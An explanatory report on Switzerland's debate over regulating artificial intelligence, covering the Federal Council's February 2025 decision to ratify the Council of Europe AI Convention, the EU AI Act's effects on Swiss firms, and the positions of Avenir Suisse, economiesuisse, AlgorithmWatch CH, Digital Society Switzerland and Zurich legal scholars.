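# Avenir Suisse and the Swiss debate over regulating artificial intelligence

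## What did the Swiss government decide about AI in 2025, and between which options?

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, decided to ratify an international treaty on AI and human rights, amend existing laws where the treaty requires it, and add voluntary measures. It decided against proposing a general AI law like the European Union's, and it left most of the details of its own approach open.

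The Federal Council proposes laws, and Parliament adopts them. Before an important bill goes to Parliament, cantons, parties and interest groups comment on the draft in a formal consultation (*Vernehmlassung*). Members of Parliament can submit a motion, which, if both chambers adopt it, instructs the Federal Council to act, or a postulate, which only asks it to examine a question and report.

Four organisations appear repeatedly in the dispute. Avenir Suisse is a free-market think tank, and economiesuisse is the umbrella federation of Swiss business. AlgorithmWatch CH campaigns on how automated decisions affect people's rights, and Digital Society Switzerland campaigns for civil liberties in the digital world. Academic lawyers and individual members of Parliament have also made proposals.

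### What Swiss law already covers

An official working group concluded in 2019 that existing Swiss law was in principle enough to deal with AI. Four years later the government wanted that conclusion checked, because many more public bodies and firms were using AI and new international rules were on the way. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) handled the legal part of the review. Its study, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), confirmed that Swiss law applies fully to AI but also found that the law needed additions.

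Much of Swiss law already applies to AI because it is technology-neutral, meaning that it governs an act or its effects, whatever tools people use. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025; hereafter the 2025 overview), on which the government based its decision, gives examples. Criminal law can deal with a person who uses an AI system to commit an offence, especially an intentional one. Liability law is based on broad clauses that courts can apply to new machines. Strict liability (liability without fault) and compulsory insurance already cover self-driving cars and drones. The Data Protection Act gives people a right to know when a machine alone has made a decision about them.

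The rules often leave closely related cases uncovered. That right to know does not extend to decisions that software prepares and a human signs off, although such software also counts as an automated decision-making system in the Swiss debate. The constitution forbids discrimination by the state, but protection against discrimination by private firms is patchy. A candidate unfairly rejected by a public office's software therefore has stronger legal protection than one unfairly rejected by a company's software. Data protection law requires an impact assessment in certain cases, but no law requires one for AI systems in general. Lawyers also disagree on whether copyright covers training an AI system on protected works, and the Federal Office of Communications expected the answer to make new rules necessary.

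### The AI Convention

The Federal Council chose to ratify a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. This framework convention (the AI Convention) deals with what AI can do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Switzerland chaired the negotiations, in which 57 countries took part, and the Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

States that join the Convention must protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. They must follow principles including transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. They must also give people legal remedies, assess the risks and harmful effects of AI systems, and set up effective oversight. They can largely choose how to do this. The Convention bans no particular use of AI and only obliges states to examine whether they need bans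 or moratoria. It does not cover national defence or most research, and each state can decide whether to apply it to national security.

The Convention's provisions apply directly to public authorities. For private actors, each state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it means to do so. The Federal Office of Justice reasoned that in Switzerland this requirement would matter only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. Such rights mainly protect people against the state, but some, such as the right to equal pay, also apply between private parties. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bär & Karrer, points out that ratification alone gives private parties no obligations or claims, which would have to come from national law.

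The Federal Office of Communications concluded that, without some state measures, voluntary action by firms would probably fall short of what the Convention requires.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and works quite differently. It is mostly product safety law, and it is an example of horizontal regulation, one set of rules for every sector. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

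- **Unacceptable:** nine prohibited practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with effect from December 2026, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.
- **High:** uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring borrowers, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Providers must assess risks, use good data and document the system in detail before they sell it.
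- **Limited:** systems that carry duties of transparency.
- **Minimal or none:** everything else, with no duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

Switzerland is outside the EU, but the EU's AI Act applies to many Swiss firms. It covers them when they put an AI system on the EU market or when someone in the EU uses the output of a system that runs in Switzerland. For example, the Act covers a Zurich company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Munich, even if the company's servers are in Switzerland.

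Manufacturers have an additional problem. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to recognise each other's conformity assessments, the checks that certain products must pass before sale, so a Swiss body can test a product for both markets. The agreement covers about two thirds of the trade in industrial goods between them by value. In 12 of its 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts and toys, products that contain AI come under the AI Act, but the agreement does not extend to the Act's requirements. A Swiss maker of a high-risk product would therefore need a second assessment by a body in the EU and an authorised representative there. Makers of medical devices have had to go through EU bodies since 2021, when new EU rules for such devices took effect, because the EU has declined to update their part of the agreement.

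The 2025 overview gave August 2027 as the start of this double burden, but that date changed when the EU amended the Act in mid-2026, partly because the technical standards that help firms show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment follow on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, which gives Swiss manufacturers an extra year. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes more cosmetic than real because they delayed the rules without addressing the underlying problem of overregulation.

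### From the mandate to the 2025 overview

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council instructed the department responsible for communications and the Department of Foreign Affairs to report by the end of 2024 on possible approaches to regulating AI. It left the outcome open, but asked for approaches compatible with the Convention and the EU AI Act, and for particular attention to fundamental rights. About 25 federal agencies contributed. Businesses, academics and campaign groups gave their views at several meetings, and officials compared the rules of 20 countries but found no model that clearly prevailed.

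Officials also surveyed federal agencies, and 41 of 66 replied. Most thought sector-specific regulation, which means changing the laws of single fields such as health or transport, was insufficient by itself, and 80 percent saw a possible role for an overarching approach. They worried that some sectors would act late and that the solutions would contradict each other. These answers are somewhat at odds with what the government later chose, but the question was mild and did not commit anyone to a particular law.

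The economic evidence was much thinner. The Federal Office of Communications found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the EU AI Act. In meetings, firms were generally critical of copying the Act in full because they feared bureaucracy. Some asked that Switzerland at least avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them. The Office could not identify a position shared by Swiss business as a whole.

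### The options

The overview sets out three approaches, each including the one before and going further. The second has two versions, so the Federal Council in effect had four options.

The least ambitious option was to keep regulating AI sector by sector. Each federal agency would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, nobody would coordinate the work on common problems, and Switzerland would stay out of the Convention. This would cost the least and leave businesses the most freedom, but it would bring legal certainty only to the sectors whose laws were amended. The Office expected diverging solutions, gaps on matters such as the transparency of decisions, and weaker protection of fundamental rights. It also feared damage to public trust and perhaps to the country's standing abroad, and thought the government's aims would be hard to meet this way.

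Ratifying the Convention would add federal coordination and some rules across sectors. The Office listed the advantages of ratification as protection at the international standard, more legal certainty, and Switzerland's reputation as a reliable partner in the AI trade. The extent of companies' obligations would depend on the version of ratification.

| | Minimal implementation | Wider implementation |
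|---|---|---|
| Private firms | More flexible and lighter duties than for the state | Duties of similar extent to the state's |
| Public register of AI systems | Possible for systems that the state uses | Possible for private systems too |
| Discrimination | Further measures possible, but no extension of fundamental rights | Possible new rights and duties, including against private discrimination |
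| Risk and impact assessments | State bodies and a small circle of private actors, in less detail | More private actors, more detail, perhaps confirmation by an authority |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, with power to investigate but not to sanction | Possible powers to issue decisions and impose sanctions |
| Coordination | An existing agency or a network of existing bodies | Possibly a new office |

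The minimal version would place less of a burden on firms and need no new institutions, but it would give fundamental rights only basic protection. The wider version would protect people better but impose more requirements on businesses.

The most ambitious approach was to ratify the Convention and also regulate AI as a product, in line with the EU AI Act. Switzerland would copy the Act's risk levels and duties, probably in a separate law. The aim was easier access to the EU market, but the EU would also have to agree to extend the mutual recognition agreement to AI. The Office thought that possible in 2028 at the earliest, after a wider package of Swiss-EU agreements had entered into force. Meanwhile, even companies that sell only in Switzerland would have to meet EU standards, and imports from countries without such rules could face new barriers.

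The Office made no cost estimate of its own for Switzerland. It used figures from the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which forecast compliance costs of 100 to 500 million euros by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. Conformity assessments could add another 2 to 5 percent. These forecasts are old and describe a far larger market, and firms that already comply with the Act to sell in the EU would probably pay nothing extra. The case against copying the EU therefore rested more on a general worry about dense regulation than on a calculation of Swiss costs.

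### The decision of 12 February 2025

The Federal Council took the middle course. It set three aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a location for innovation, to safeguard fundamental rights (economic freedom included), and to increase public trust in AI. The Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* gives the substance of the decision in three points:

1. Switzerland will incorporate the AI Convention into its own law.
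2. Where this requires legislative changes, they should be as sector-specific as possible. General rules across sectors are confined to central areas that bear on fundamental rights, such as data protection.
3. Measures without legal force, such as voluntary declarations by firms or solutions devised by an industry, will help to implement the Convention.

Work on AI rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport, was to continue alongside, as the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) announced.

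The government said it chose a mix of binding and voluntary measures because binding ones would make the legal framework safer, while voluntary ones would allow for AI's rapid development and its potential. Much of the remaining reasoning came from the overview, which said that existing technology-neutral law was a stable foundation but could not satisfactorily meet the three aims by itself, and that following the EU could hold back the economy to some extent.

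It is unclear from these points whether the government wanted the minimal or the wider version of the Convention. Its preference for sector-specific changes suggests the minimal one. But the Federal Office of Communications had found that even minimal implementation appeared to need some measures across sectors, and it had left open whether these belonged in existing laws or a new one. So rejecting a Swiss copy of the EU AI Act did not rule out a new Swiss law on AI. Much depends on how broadly the drafters interpret "central areas".

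On the day of the decision, economiesuisse welcomed the government's approach in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*. Critics in Parliament soon asked why it contained no explicit bans, and datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* reproduces their questions. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026) from the Bern University of Applied Sciences.

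Switzerland has signed the treaty, but it becomes binding only if Parliament approves it, and voters can demand a referendum. The Federal Council gave the Department of Justice and Police until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The communications department had the same deadline to plan the voluntary measures, paying particular attention to compatibility with the rules of Switzerland's main trading partners. The consultation has since been delayed to spring 2027, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

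## What did Avenir Suisse argue, and how close was it to economiesuisse?

Avenir Suisse has argued against a special tax on AI and for leaving retraining largely to workers and employers. Its main publication on AI is about jobs. A limited search found no statement from it for or against a Swiss AI law, though one may exist. economiesuisse has openly opposed an AI law on the EU model since at least December 2023. Both organisations favour free markets, but there is only indirect evidence that they agree on AI regulation.

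### A think tank and a business federation

Avenir Suisse dates from 2000 and employs about 30 people in Zurich and Lausanne. More than 140 companies, private individuals and foundations fund it, according to its January 2025 self-portrait, *The Think Tank for Switzerland*. The think tank accepts no commissioned research, has a scientific advisory board review its analyses, and stays out of political campaigns and consultations.

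economiesuisse worked out its position on AI over several months with experts from various industries, and it presents the result as the view of Swiss business. Avenir Suisse has donors but no membership to speak for, and only the two authors and the director, Jürg Müller, take responsibility for its 2024 analysis of AI. That doesn't make it neutral, since companies are among its donors and it is openly committed to liberal economic ideas. But it will probably say nothing when the AI bill goes to consultation, and nobody should read approval or disapproval into that.

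### The 2024 analysis of jobs

In *Zukunftssichere Berufe?* ("Future-proof jobs?"), Schnell and Salvi (2024) asked which Swiss occupations AI was likely to help and which it might compete with. They gave each occupation two scores.

The exposure score measures how far AI can cover the abilities an occupation requires. Schnell and Salvi took it from American economists, who compared what AI applications could do with human abilities such as near vision or oral expression, and weighted each ability by its importance for the job. A high score means that AI will affect the occupation a lot, for better or worse.

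The complementarity score estimates which of the two will happen. It is higher for jobs in which errors have serious consequences, other people's safety is at stake, personal contact matters or training takes a long time, and lower for jobs with more routine work. The score is based on the assumption that people will want a human in charge of sensitive decisions, so AI will assist the worker.

Air traffic controllers have an exposure score of 0.83, because they depend on listening, speaking clearly and watching, and AI could transcribe radio conversations or make aircraft easier to see. Pilots score only 0.56 for exposure. They score higher on complementarity, at 0.73 compared with 0.58 for controllers, partly because they carry more responsibility and their work is less structured.

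Schnell and Salvi applied the scores to data from the Swiss labour force survey of 2022. They split the occupations at the median of each score, which produced four groups:

| | High complementarity | Low complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | AI makes workers more productive (judges, lawyers) | AI may compete with workers (call-centre staff) |
| Low exposure | AI gives some support (police officers) | AI changes little (hairdressers) |

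About 90 percent of managers were in the top left group, and 80 percent of office workers were in the top right. Those office workers numbered 490,000, about 380,000 of them with no specialisation. A quarter of university graduates were also in occupations with which AI might compete, so a degree gave only partial protection. Including technical and academic occupations, the total was more than a million people.

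These numbers are best read as a ranking of occupations at an early stage of the technology. Because Schnell and Salvi divided occupations at the median, about a quarter of the workforce was likely to land in the endangered group however capable AI was. They said themselves that this share was unsurprising and that belonging to the group did not mean losing one's job. The exposure scores also came from a 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT.

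A year later, *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt* (Kläui and Siegenthaler, 2025) provided some evidence of what had happened. Kläui and Siegenthaler, who work at KOF, an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, used unemployment records and online job advertisements to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up substantially, and compared the most exposed third with the least exposed third.

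Unemployment in the two groups moved in parallel from 2016 to 2022, then diverged. By the year to August 2025, the number of unemployed people aged 20 to 49 had risen about 27 percent more in the highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. The difference was somewhat smaller among older workers. Job advertisements in the highly exposed occupations were 38 percent lower relative to the least exposed ones, but this figure is less certain because advertisements in the two groups had already diverged in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

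This supports Schnell and Salvi's general concern, but the ranking of occupations was different. Unemployment rose fastest among programmers, software developers and systems analysts. For general office workers, the difference from the least exposed occupations was small or negative. Schnell and Salvi had also considered IT specialists endangered, but they had singled out office work as especially at risk.

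The KOF figures only compare groups of occupations, so they cannot show how many jobs AI has destroyed. Kläui and Siegenthaler note that jobs lost in one group could in principle reappear in the other, and total Swiss employment grew by 7.4 percent between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025.

### What Avenir Suisse wanted politicians to do

In the last chapter of the analysis, Schnell and Salvi recommended that the state do rather little. They argued first that further training should remain a private matter, because it mainly benefits the people who take it, whereas compulsory schooling benefits the whole economy. They therefore did not consider public investment in further training a priority, and thought business and professional associations should work out what training their fields need.

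Schnell and Salvi concluded that better-educated people were well prepared to acquire AI skills. In their figures, 32 percent of residents with a tertiary qualification took at least four courses a year, compared with 21 percent of those with an upper secondary qualification and 15 percent of those with only compulsory schooling. But many office workers, the group they worried about most, enter the job through a commercial apprenticeship, which is an upper secondary qualification, so this group trains less than graduates do. Schnell and Salvi noted that a recent reform had given technology its own place in that apprenticeship. They also noted that interest in commercial apprenticeships had already fallen among young people planning an apprenticeship, from about 21 percent to 17 percent in spring 2024.

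Schnell and Salvi also wanted to make it easier to move between vocational paths. Women were slightly more likely than men to be in endangered occupations (27 against 24 percent). Schnell and Salvi attributed this to different choices of education and career. They thought more flexible paths, and jobs that are easier to combine with a family, would improve women's position.

The firmest recommendation was against a tax on AI. Schnell and Salvi expected calls for one, because AI seemed likely to benefit people who were already well paid. The median hourly wage in the occupations that stood to gain most was 52 francs, against 38 francs overall. They gave three reasons to refuse:

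1. Nobody can draw a clear line between AI and ordinary technical progress, so tax law would need constant updating.
2. Firms would choose the technology with the lowest tax over the most productive one, and slower growth would hold down everyone's wages.
3. The state already taxes the profits that machines earn for their owners, so a special tax would hit them twice.

A supporter of such a tax could dispute the third reason by arguing that when software replaces an employee, the state loses the income tax and social contributions on the salary, and the tax on profits may not make up for that loss.

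Finally, Schnell and Salvi pointed to the flexibility of the Swiss labour market. They wrote that about 16 percent of jobs disappear each year and even more are created. Between 2002 and 2022, people started roughly 14.5 million jobs, while 13.7 million ended. Because the population is ageing and skilled workers are scarce, they thought AI might even fill gaps in the workforce. They saw particular potential in public administration, where higher productivity could slow the growth in staff or free people to work for private firms. But they thought it impossible to foresee all the consequences of a change like AI.

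### Avenir Suisse on regulation

None of these recommendations concerns an AI law. Schnell and Salvi do not mention the EU AI Act or discuss who should be liable for an AI system's errors or how to protect people against discrimination by software. Their analysis could not have responded to the government's decision of February 2025 because it appeared three months earlier.

Avenir Suisse returned to the subject in July 2026 with an interview of Patrick Leisibach, one of its staff. Its *Newsletter Nr. 28/2026* (2026) said the interview covered which kinds of work are under pressure and why using AI confidently is becoming a decisive competitive advantage. In the headline, Leisibach warns that AI could, in the extreme case, become a substitute religion. The announcement does not mention regulation.

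The best indication of the think tank's view on copying EU rules comes from another field, sustainability reporting. In October 2025, Avenir Suisse (2025) criticised the Federal Council's plan to adopt the EU's sustainability reporting directive, which requires companies to publish detailed data on their environmental and social record. Two of its researchers, Michele Salvi and Philippe Güttinger, had calculated that the costs would be very high, especially for small and medium-sized firms. They recommended that Switzerland evaluate its existing rules before adding more, and the think tank pointed out that the EU itself was considering lighter requirements.

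This suggests that Avenir Suisse would probably be sceptical of a Swiss copy of the AI Act, but that is only an inference. The objection to the reporting directive rested on a calculation of its cost to Swiss firms, and the limited search found no such calculation by Avenir Suisse for AI rules. A think tank could also reject a reporting duty and still accept safety checks on, say, software in medical devices.

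### economiesuisse's case against an AI law

The federation economiesuisse set out its position most fully in *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), published two weeks after the Federal Council ordered its review of the options. It mainly argues that Swiss law already covers AI because the law is technology-neutral. A company that competes unfairly breaks the law on unfair competition whether or not it uses AI, and a deepfake that insults someone can violate that person's rights under civil law.

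The federation also argued that a precise legal definition of AI is impossible. An AI law has to define what it covers, and because the technology changes quickly, legislators would have to keep revising it. economiesuisse expected a Swiss AI law to be out of date by the time it took effect. It preferred to let the courts apply general rules to concrete cases, with Parliament stepping in only where there was a clear gap or too much legal uncertainty.

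Its model was the Swiss approach to blockchain, the shared digital ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Parliament amended several existing laws rather than writing a separate one for blockchain, aiming to increase legal certainty, remove obstacles and limit new risks. This is a good precedent for amending existing laws, but perhaps a weaker one for a task as large as regulating AI. The blockchain changes mostly concerned financial and commercial law, while economiesuisse itself expects AI to affect nearly every part of society and the economy.

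economiesuisse saw some open questions, above all on liability. If a robot mower cuts down the neighbour's flowers, the neighbour will want compensation from the owner, who will want to recover it from the manufacturer. It was unclear whether an AI system counted as a product under Swiss product liability law. The federation wanted legislators to consider the matter seriously, as the EU was doing. It saw no urgent need to change intellectual property law.

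economiesuisse was more confident about existing protection against discrimination than the evidence warranted. It cited the constitution, special laws on gender and disability, and the view of many legal scholars that refusing someone a contract for improper reasons can violate their personal rights, though it acknowledged that this last protection is not absolute. The Federal Office of Justice later found protection against private discrimination patchy. Interests conflict here, because economiesuisse regards the freedom to tailor offers to individual customers as a precondition of free competition, but such tailoring can also lead to unfair treatment by software.

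### The 28 billion franc estimate

In November 2024, *KI-Standort Schweiz*, a white paper that the consulting firm PwC wrote with economiesuisse and Swico, estimated that AI could add about 28 billion francs to the Swiss economy within ten years. This is 3.6 percent of gross value added, or roughly a third of a percent a year.

The calculation started from four existing studies of how AI might affect revenue and jobs in different industries, two from PwC's own network, one from McKinsey and one from Goldman Sachs. The authors matched the results to 20 sectors of the Swiss economy and generally averaged them where the studies differed. This gave a rise in total output of 65 billion francs. Output includes goods and services that firms buy from each other, so the authors counted only 43 percent of the increase, or 28 billion, as additional value. They describe the 43 percent as labour's share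 of output, but by their own figures it matches value added's share of output.

They also assumed that wages and the total number of jobs would stay the same, and scaled the expected job gains to match the expected losses, at 20.6 percent of jobs each. So the estimate can illustrate how jobs might move between sectors, but it isn't evidence that AI will leave overall employment intact. To support that claim, PwC argued separately that earlier technologies had created enough new work to make up for what they replaced.

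The 28 billion is an estimate of what AI might bring Switzerland, not of what an AI law would cost. The authors did not calculate how much of it the country would lose under stricter rules. Yet the summary warns that without intelligent rules Switzerland risks forgoing the whole sum, which a reader could easily mistake for a measured cost of regulation.

The sponsors had an interest in the conclusion. PwC sells AI systems, and the white paper presents several of them as success stories, including software that looks for insider trading on the Swiss stock exchange. Swico represents the IT and internet industry, and its *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024) had set out demands on the industry's behalf four months earlier. This doesn't make the number wrong, and PwC cites higher estimates of 80 to 85 billion francs from Implement Consulting Group, which assumes widespread adoption,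 and 92 billion from Accenture. The wide range suggests that the results depend mostly on the assumptions.

### Would an AI law slow innovation?

The white paper compares three options: leaving the law as it is, amending existing laws where necessary, and writing a new AI law. The authors rated each option on seven criteria, such as international compatibility and proportionate effort, based purely on their own judgement. They rated amending existing laws highest.

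They argue that a new law would make firms spend money on compliance that they could have spent on research, and that small firms and start-ups would struggle most. Detailed rules would be a bet on one path of technical development, which might turn out to be the wrong one. They also argue that specialists and investors could go elsewhere, and that a small exporting country, unlike the EU, has no large home market to compensate firms for the extra cost.

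This is plausible, especially for small firms, though the authors offered no measurement of it. But in their first scenario, they argued that doing nothing would deter investment too, because companies would not know who was liable or which automated processes were legal. If uncertainty is that harmful, clear rules have economic value. PwC listed legal certainty among the advantages of a new AI law, though it also called such a law very restrictive. The dispute is about whether targeted amendments can provide enough of that certainty.

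One of the white paper's examples suggests that they sometimes can. Under the road traffic law as revised in 2023, the Federal Council can decide when drivers may take their hands off the wheel and on which routes driverless vehicles may run. Parliament set the principles and left the details until the technology was ready. But this worked in a field that already had its own law and a responsible authority, which some uses of AI lack.

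When the government chose its course in February 2025, economiesuisse saw the decision as confirming its view that many Swiss laws were already fit for AI. It particularly welcomed industry agreements and voluntary declarations by companies. Two weeks later its president, Christoph Mäder, repeated the case in the federation's *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln* (2025). He now cited a gain of 80 to 85 billion francs a year, about three times the white paper's figure. The estimate comes from a study that the federation published with Google, and it assumes that the country uses AI intensively.

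Both statements call for Swiss rules that are compatible with the EU's, to prevent new trade barriers, but reject copying the AI Act. Neither explains how Swiss manufacturers would then avoid the second assessment in the EU. In the 2025 overview, only the option of following the Act was meant to avoid it.

### Where the two agree and differ

Avenir Suisse and economiesuisse agree most closely on the difficulty of defining AI. Schnell and Salvi rejected an AI tax because nobody can say where AI ends and ordinary technology begins, and economiesuisse rejected an AI law for nearly the same reason. Both organisations also expect markets to adapt better than detailed state planning would. The argument against the tax is a reason to doubt a general AI law, but not necessarily to reject one, because a law, unlike a tax on all AI, can define AI by its use, for example in hiring or lending.

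They differed on jobs. PwC and its partners expected no unusual disruption and projected that information and communication would gain more jobs than any other sector, an increase of about 21 percent. Schnell and Salvi put more than half of that sector's workers in the endangered group. The KOF results for programmers and software developers fit Avenir Suisse's view better so far, but they cover less than three years, and the white paper looked ten years ahead.

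Avenir Suisse and economiesuisse are hard to compare on the questions the government now has to settle. economiesuisse has taken positions on liability, transparency, discrimination and the AI Act, and in 2023 it expected the AI Convention to require only limited changes to Swiss law. The limited search found no Avenir Suisse position on any of these subjects.

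## What rules did AlgorithmWatch CH, Digital Society Switzerland and academic lawyers propose?

All three wanted more binding rules for private companies than economiesuisse did, but none asked Switzerland to copy the EU AI Act. AlgorithmWatch CH wanted to change many laws at once. Digital Society Switzerland designed a detailed framework for automated decisions and was open to putting it in a separate law. A group of academics at the University of Zurich preferred to amend existing laws and suggested a general law against discrimination by private parties.

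### AlgorithmWatch CH

AlgorithmWatch CH set out its demands in *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024) ("Which AI do we want?"), three months before the government's decision. It doubted that a single AI law was the right way to protect fundamental rights, democracy and sustainability together. It preferred targeted changes in particular fields, supplemented by requirements that apply everywhere, such as data protection. It wanted Parliament to write the important rules itself and not leave too much to standards bodies dominated by industry. As a first step, it called for Switzerland to ratify the AI Convention and then implement it ambitiously.

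This is close in form to what the government chose, but differs in how much the new rules would require, especially on fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch CH wants to extend protection against discrimination to private actors, make impact assessments compulsory, and make it easier for victims to prove their case and sue together. In September 2024 it asked the Federal Council to prioritise such protection, in an appeal backed by 45 organisations, more than 70 people from academia and business, and members of Parliament from six parties.

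Public authorities would have stricter duties. They would list their systems in a public register. They would also have to tell people when software had contributed to a decision, even if an official made the final choice, and give reasons.

AlgorithmWatch CH regards bans as a last resort, but it wants to ban biometric recognition in public places, most emotion recognition, some software for predicting crime, and social scoring by the state or by companies. It would also bar firms from selling or exporting the banned technology.

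On democracy, the group focuses on social media, search engines and chatbots. Platforms would have to disclose how their recommendation systems work and give researchers access to data. Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, would have to assess and reduce the risks to fundamental rights and democracy. If harm occurred, they would have to show that they had done enough to prevent it. AlgorithmWatch CH cites its own investigation before the 2023 federal elections, in which language models often gave wrong, misleading or outdated answers to important questions. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about today's chatbots, but the question of who should be responsible for their mistakes remains open.

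The demands on market power and sustainability go furthest beyond the government's plan. Müller and Pannatier write in *Which AI do we want?* that there is no AI today without Big Tech. AlgorithmWatch CH therefore wants the authorities to consider new competition rules that stop dominant firms from favouring their own services. AI providers would have to measure and publish their environmental impact. Technology companies would have to check working conditions along their supply chains, including those of the people who label training data.

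AlgorithmWatch CH proposes little for the manufacturers who face a second assessment in the EU. It says only, in a footnote, that someone must examine how to keep Swiss rules on product safety and liability compatible with EU law.

The group was lukewarm about the February 2025 decision. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* quotes the group as calling the strategy "a step in the right direction" but "timid and not very far-sighted". The group wanted the government to act faster on sustainability, people's rights and the dominance of a few companies.

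### Did lobbying delay regulation?

In June 2026, the Swiss news site Watson published an interview by Heimann with Angela Müller, who directs AlgorithmWatch CH. The headline presents *«Resultat intensiver Lobby-Arbeit»* ("the result of intensive lobbying") as her explanation of why Switzerland is slow to act.

In the interview, Müller argues that public offices, schools, media and companies can hardly avoid the products of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and that these firms combine market power with power over public opinion. This would explain why they could lobby effectively, but to show that lobbying delayed the Swiss bill, one would need to know who met which officials and what changed afterwards. A limited search found no reply from business.

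The business groups economiesuisse and Swico tried to influence the decision by publishing their demands, and the government's choice matched many of them. But AlgorithmWatch CH and the Zurich academics also opposed a single AI law, so the lack of one is poor evidence of successful lobbying. Müller's claim is more plausible when applied to the pace of the work and to how few duties the government has planned for private firms.

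### Digital Society Switzerland's proposed law

In 2023, AlgorithmWatch CH and Digital Society Switzerland joined other organisations in a two-page list of basic demands on transparency, discrimination and responsibility, *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen*. Digital Society Switzerland then developed its own, much more detailed framework.

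The framework covers automated decision-making systems, including those that only support a human decision. *Position Paper on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues, 2024) avoids the term AI and defines the systems by their effects. The rules apply if a system produces individual decisions that affect people's freedom, life, health, or economic or social situation. A simple formula for scoring job applicants would presumably count, while advanced AI that removes noise from recordings would not. This largely avoids economiesuisse's objection that nobody can define AI precisely enough for a law.

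The organisation that uses a system would put it into one of three risk categories, based on how severe and how likely the harm is, how many people the system affects, whether they can avoid it, and how easy it is to reverse a mistake.

| Category | Examples | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pollen forecasts, checks on food packaging | A short, understandable reason for the classification |
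| High risk | Selecting job applicants, assessing claims for social benefits, ranking content on social media | A systematic risk analysis, a notice that software is in use, information on its purpose, data and criteria, and regular reviews |
| Unacceptable risk | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, asylum and court decisions, surveillance of employees | A ban |

Public authorities would have to disclose more about their high-risk systems, including the numerical weights the software gives to different factors. If disclosure would reveal personal data, the supervisory authority and approved campaign groups would inspect the system instead.

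The same technology can fall into different categories. Emotion recognition might be illegal in a job interview but legal in an art exhibition. Sommer and colleagues consider their categories compatible with the EU AI Act, though more dependent on context than the Act's. Unlike AlgorithmWatch CH, they see no direct advantage in making impact assessments compulsory. They would require certification only for a few standardised products, such as defibrillators, because they fear broader certification would lead companies to shift responsibility to the certifiers.

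A new supervisory authority would advise organisations, collect complaints and investigate suspicious cases at the federal, cantonal and municipal levels. It would have its own budget and would not take instructions from anyone. It could demand access to a system, issue orders and impose penalties, but the courts would have the final say.

Penalties would depend on a company's turnover, but Sommer and colleagues named no percentage. They wanted amounts too large for a firm to budget for as a normal business risk. The company would pay rather than individual employees, because the fault usually lies in how the firm is organised. Firms that had classified their systems carefully and in good faith would not be penalised.

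Affected people could also sue, alone or as a group, and so could associations that work throughout Switzerland. Because trade secrecy makes evidence hard to get, the burden of proof would shift to the company once a court admitted the case. The company would have to show that it had classified its system correctly and met its duties.

Self-classification is the weakest part of this design. An employer that wrongly declares its software low-risk does not have to post a notice, so the people who could complain may never learn about the software. Sommer and colleagues expect questionable systems to be discovered quickly, but they offer no evidence for this. As a safeguard, they propose that Parliament delete the word "exclusively" from the Data Protection Act's duty to inform people, which could extend that duty to partly automated decisions.

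Sommer and colleagues left open whether their proposals should go into existing laws or a new one. They saw two advantages in a separate act. It could contain the definitions and risk categories that the various laws would need to share, and it could provide for the new authority, which would hardly fit into any existing law.

A limited search found no direct response from Digital Society Switzerland to the February 2025 decision. In January 2026 it joined AlgorithmWatch CH and two other organisations in *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume* (2026), a statement on the government's draft law for communication platforms and search engines. The four organisations welcomed the draft and asked that it leave no legal gaps for AI.

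### The academic lawyers

The University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, a research network unconnected to the similarly named campaign group, published *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The paper's 16 authors include the lawyers Florent Thouvenin, Nadja Braun Binder and Melinda Lohmann, as well as computer scientists and social scientists. Another author, Matthias Spielkamp, co-founded AlgorithmWatch, which may partly explain why the two organisations' proposals are so similar. Three federal officials who represented Switzerland in the Council of Europe's early work on AI also took part in the workshop behind the paper.

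The authors concentrated on five problems:

1. People often cannot tell that they are dealing with software, or understand its decisions.
2. Software can discriminate, for instance because its training data reflect existing prejudice.
3. It can manipulate voters and consumers efficiently and on a large scale.
4. When it causes damage, it is hard to establish who is liable.
5. It processes personal data, which need protection and security.

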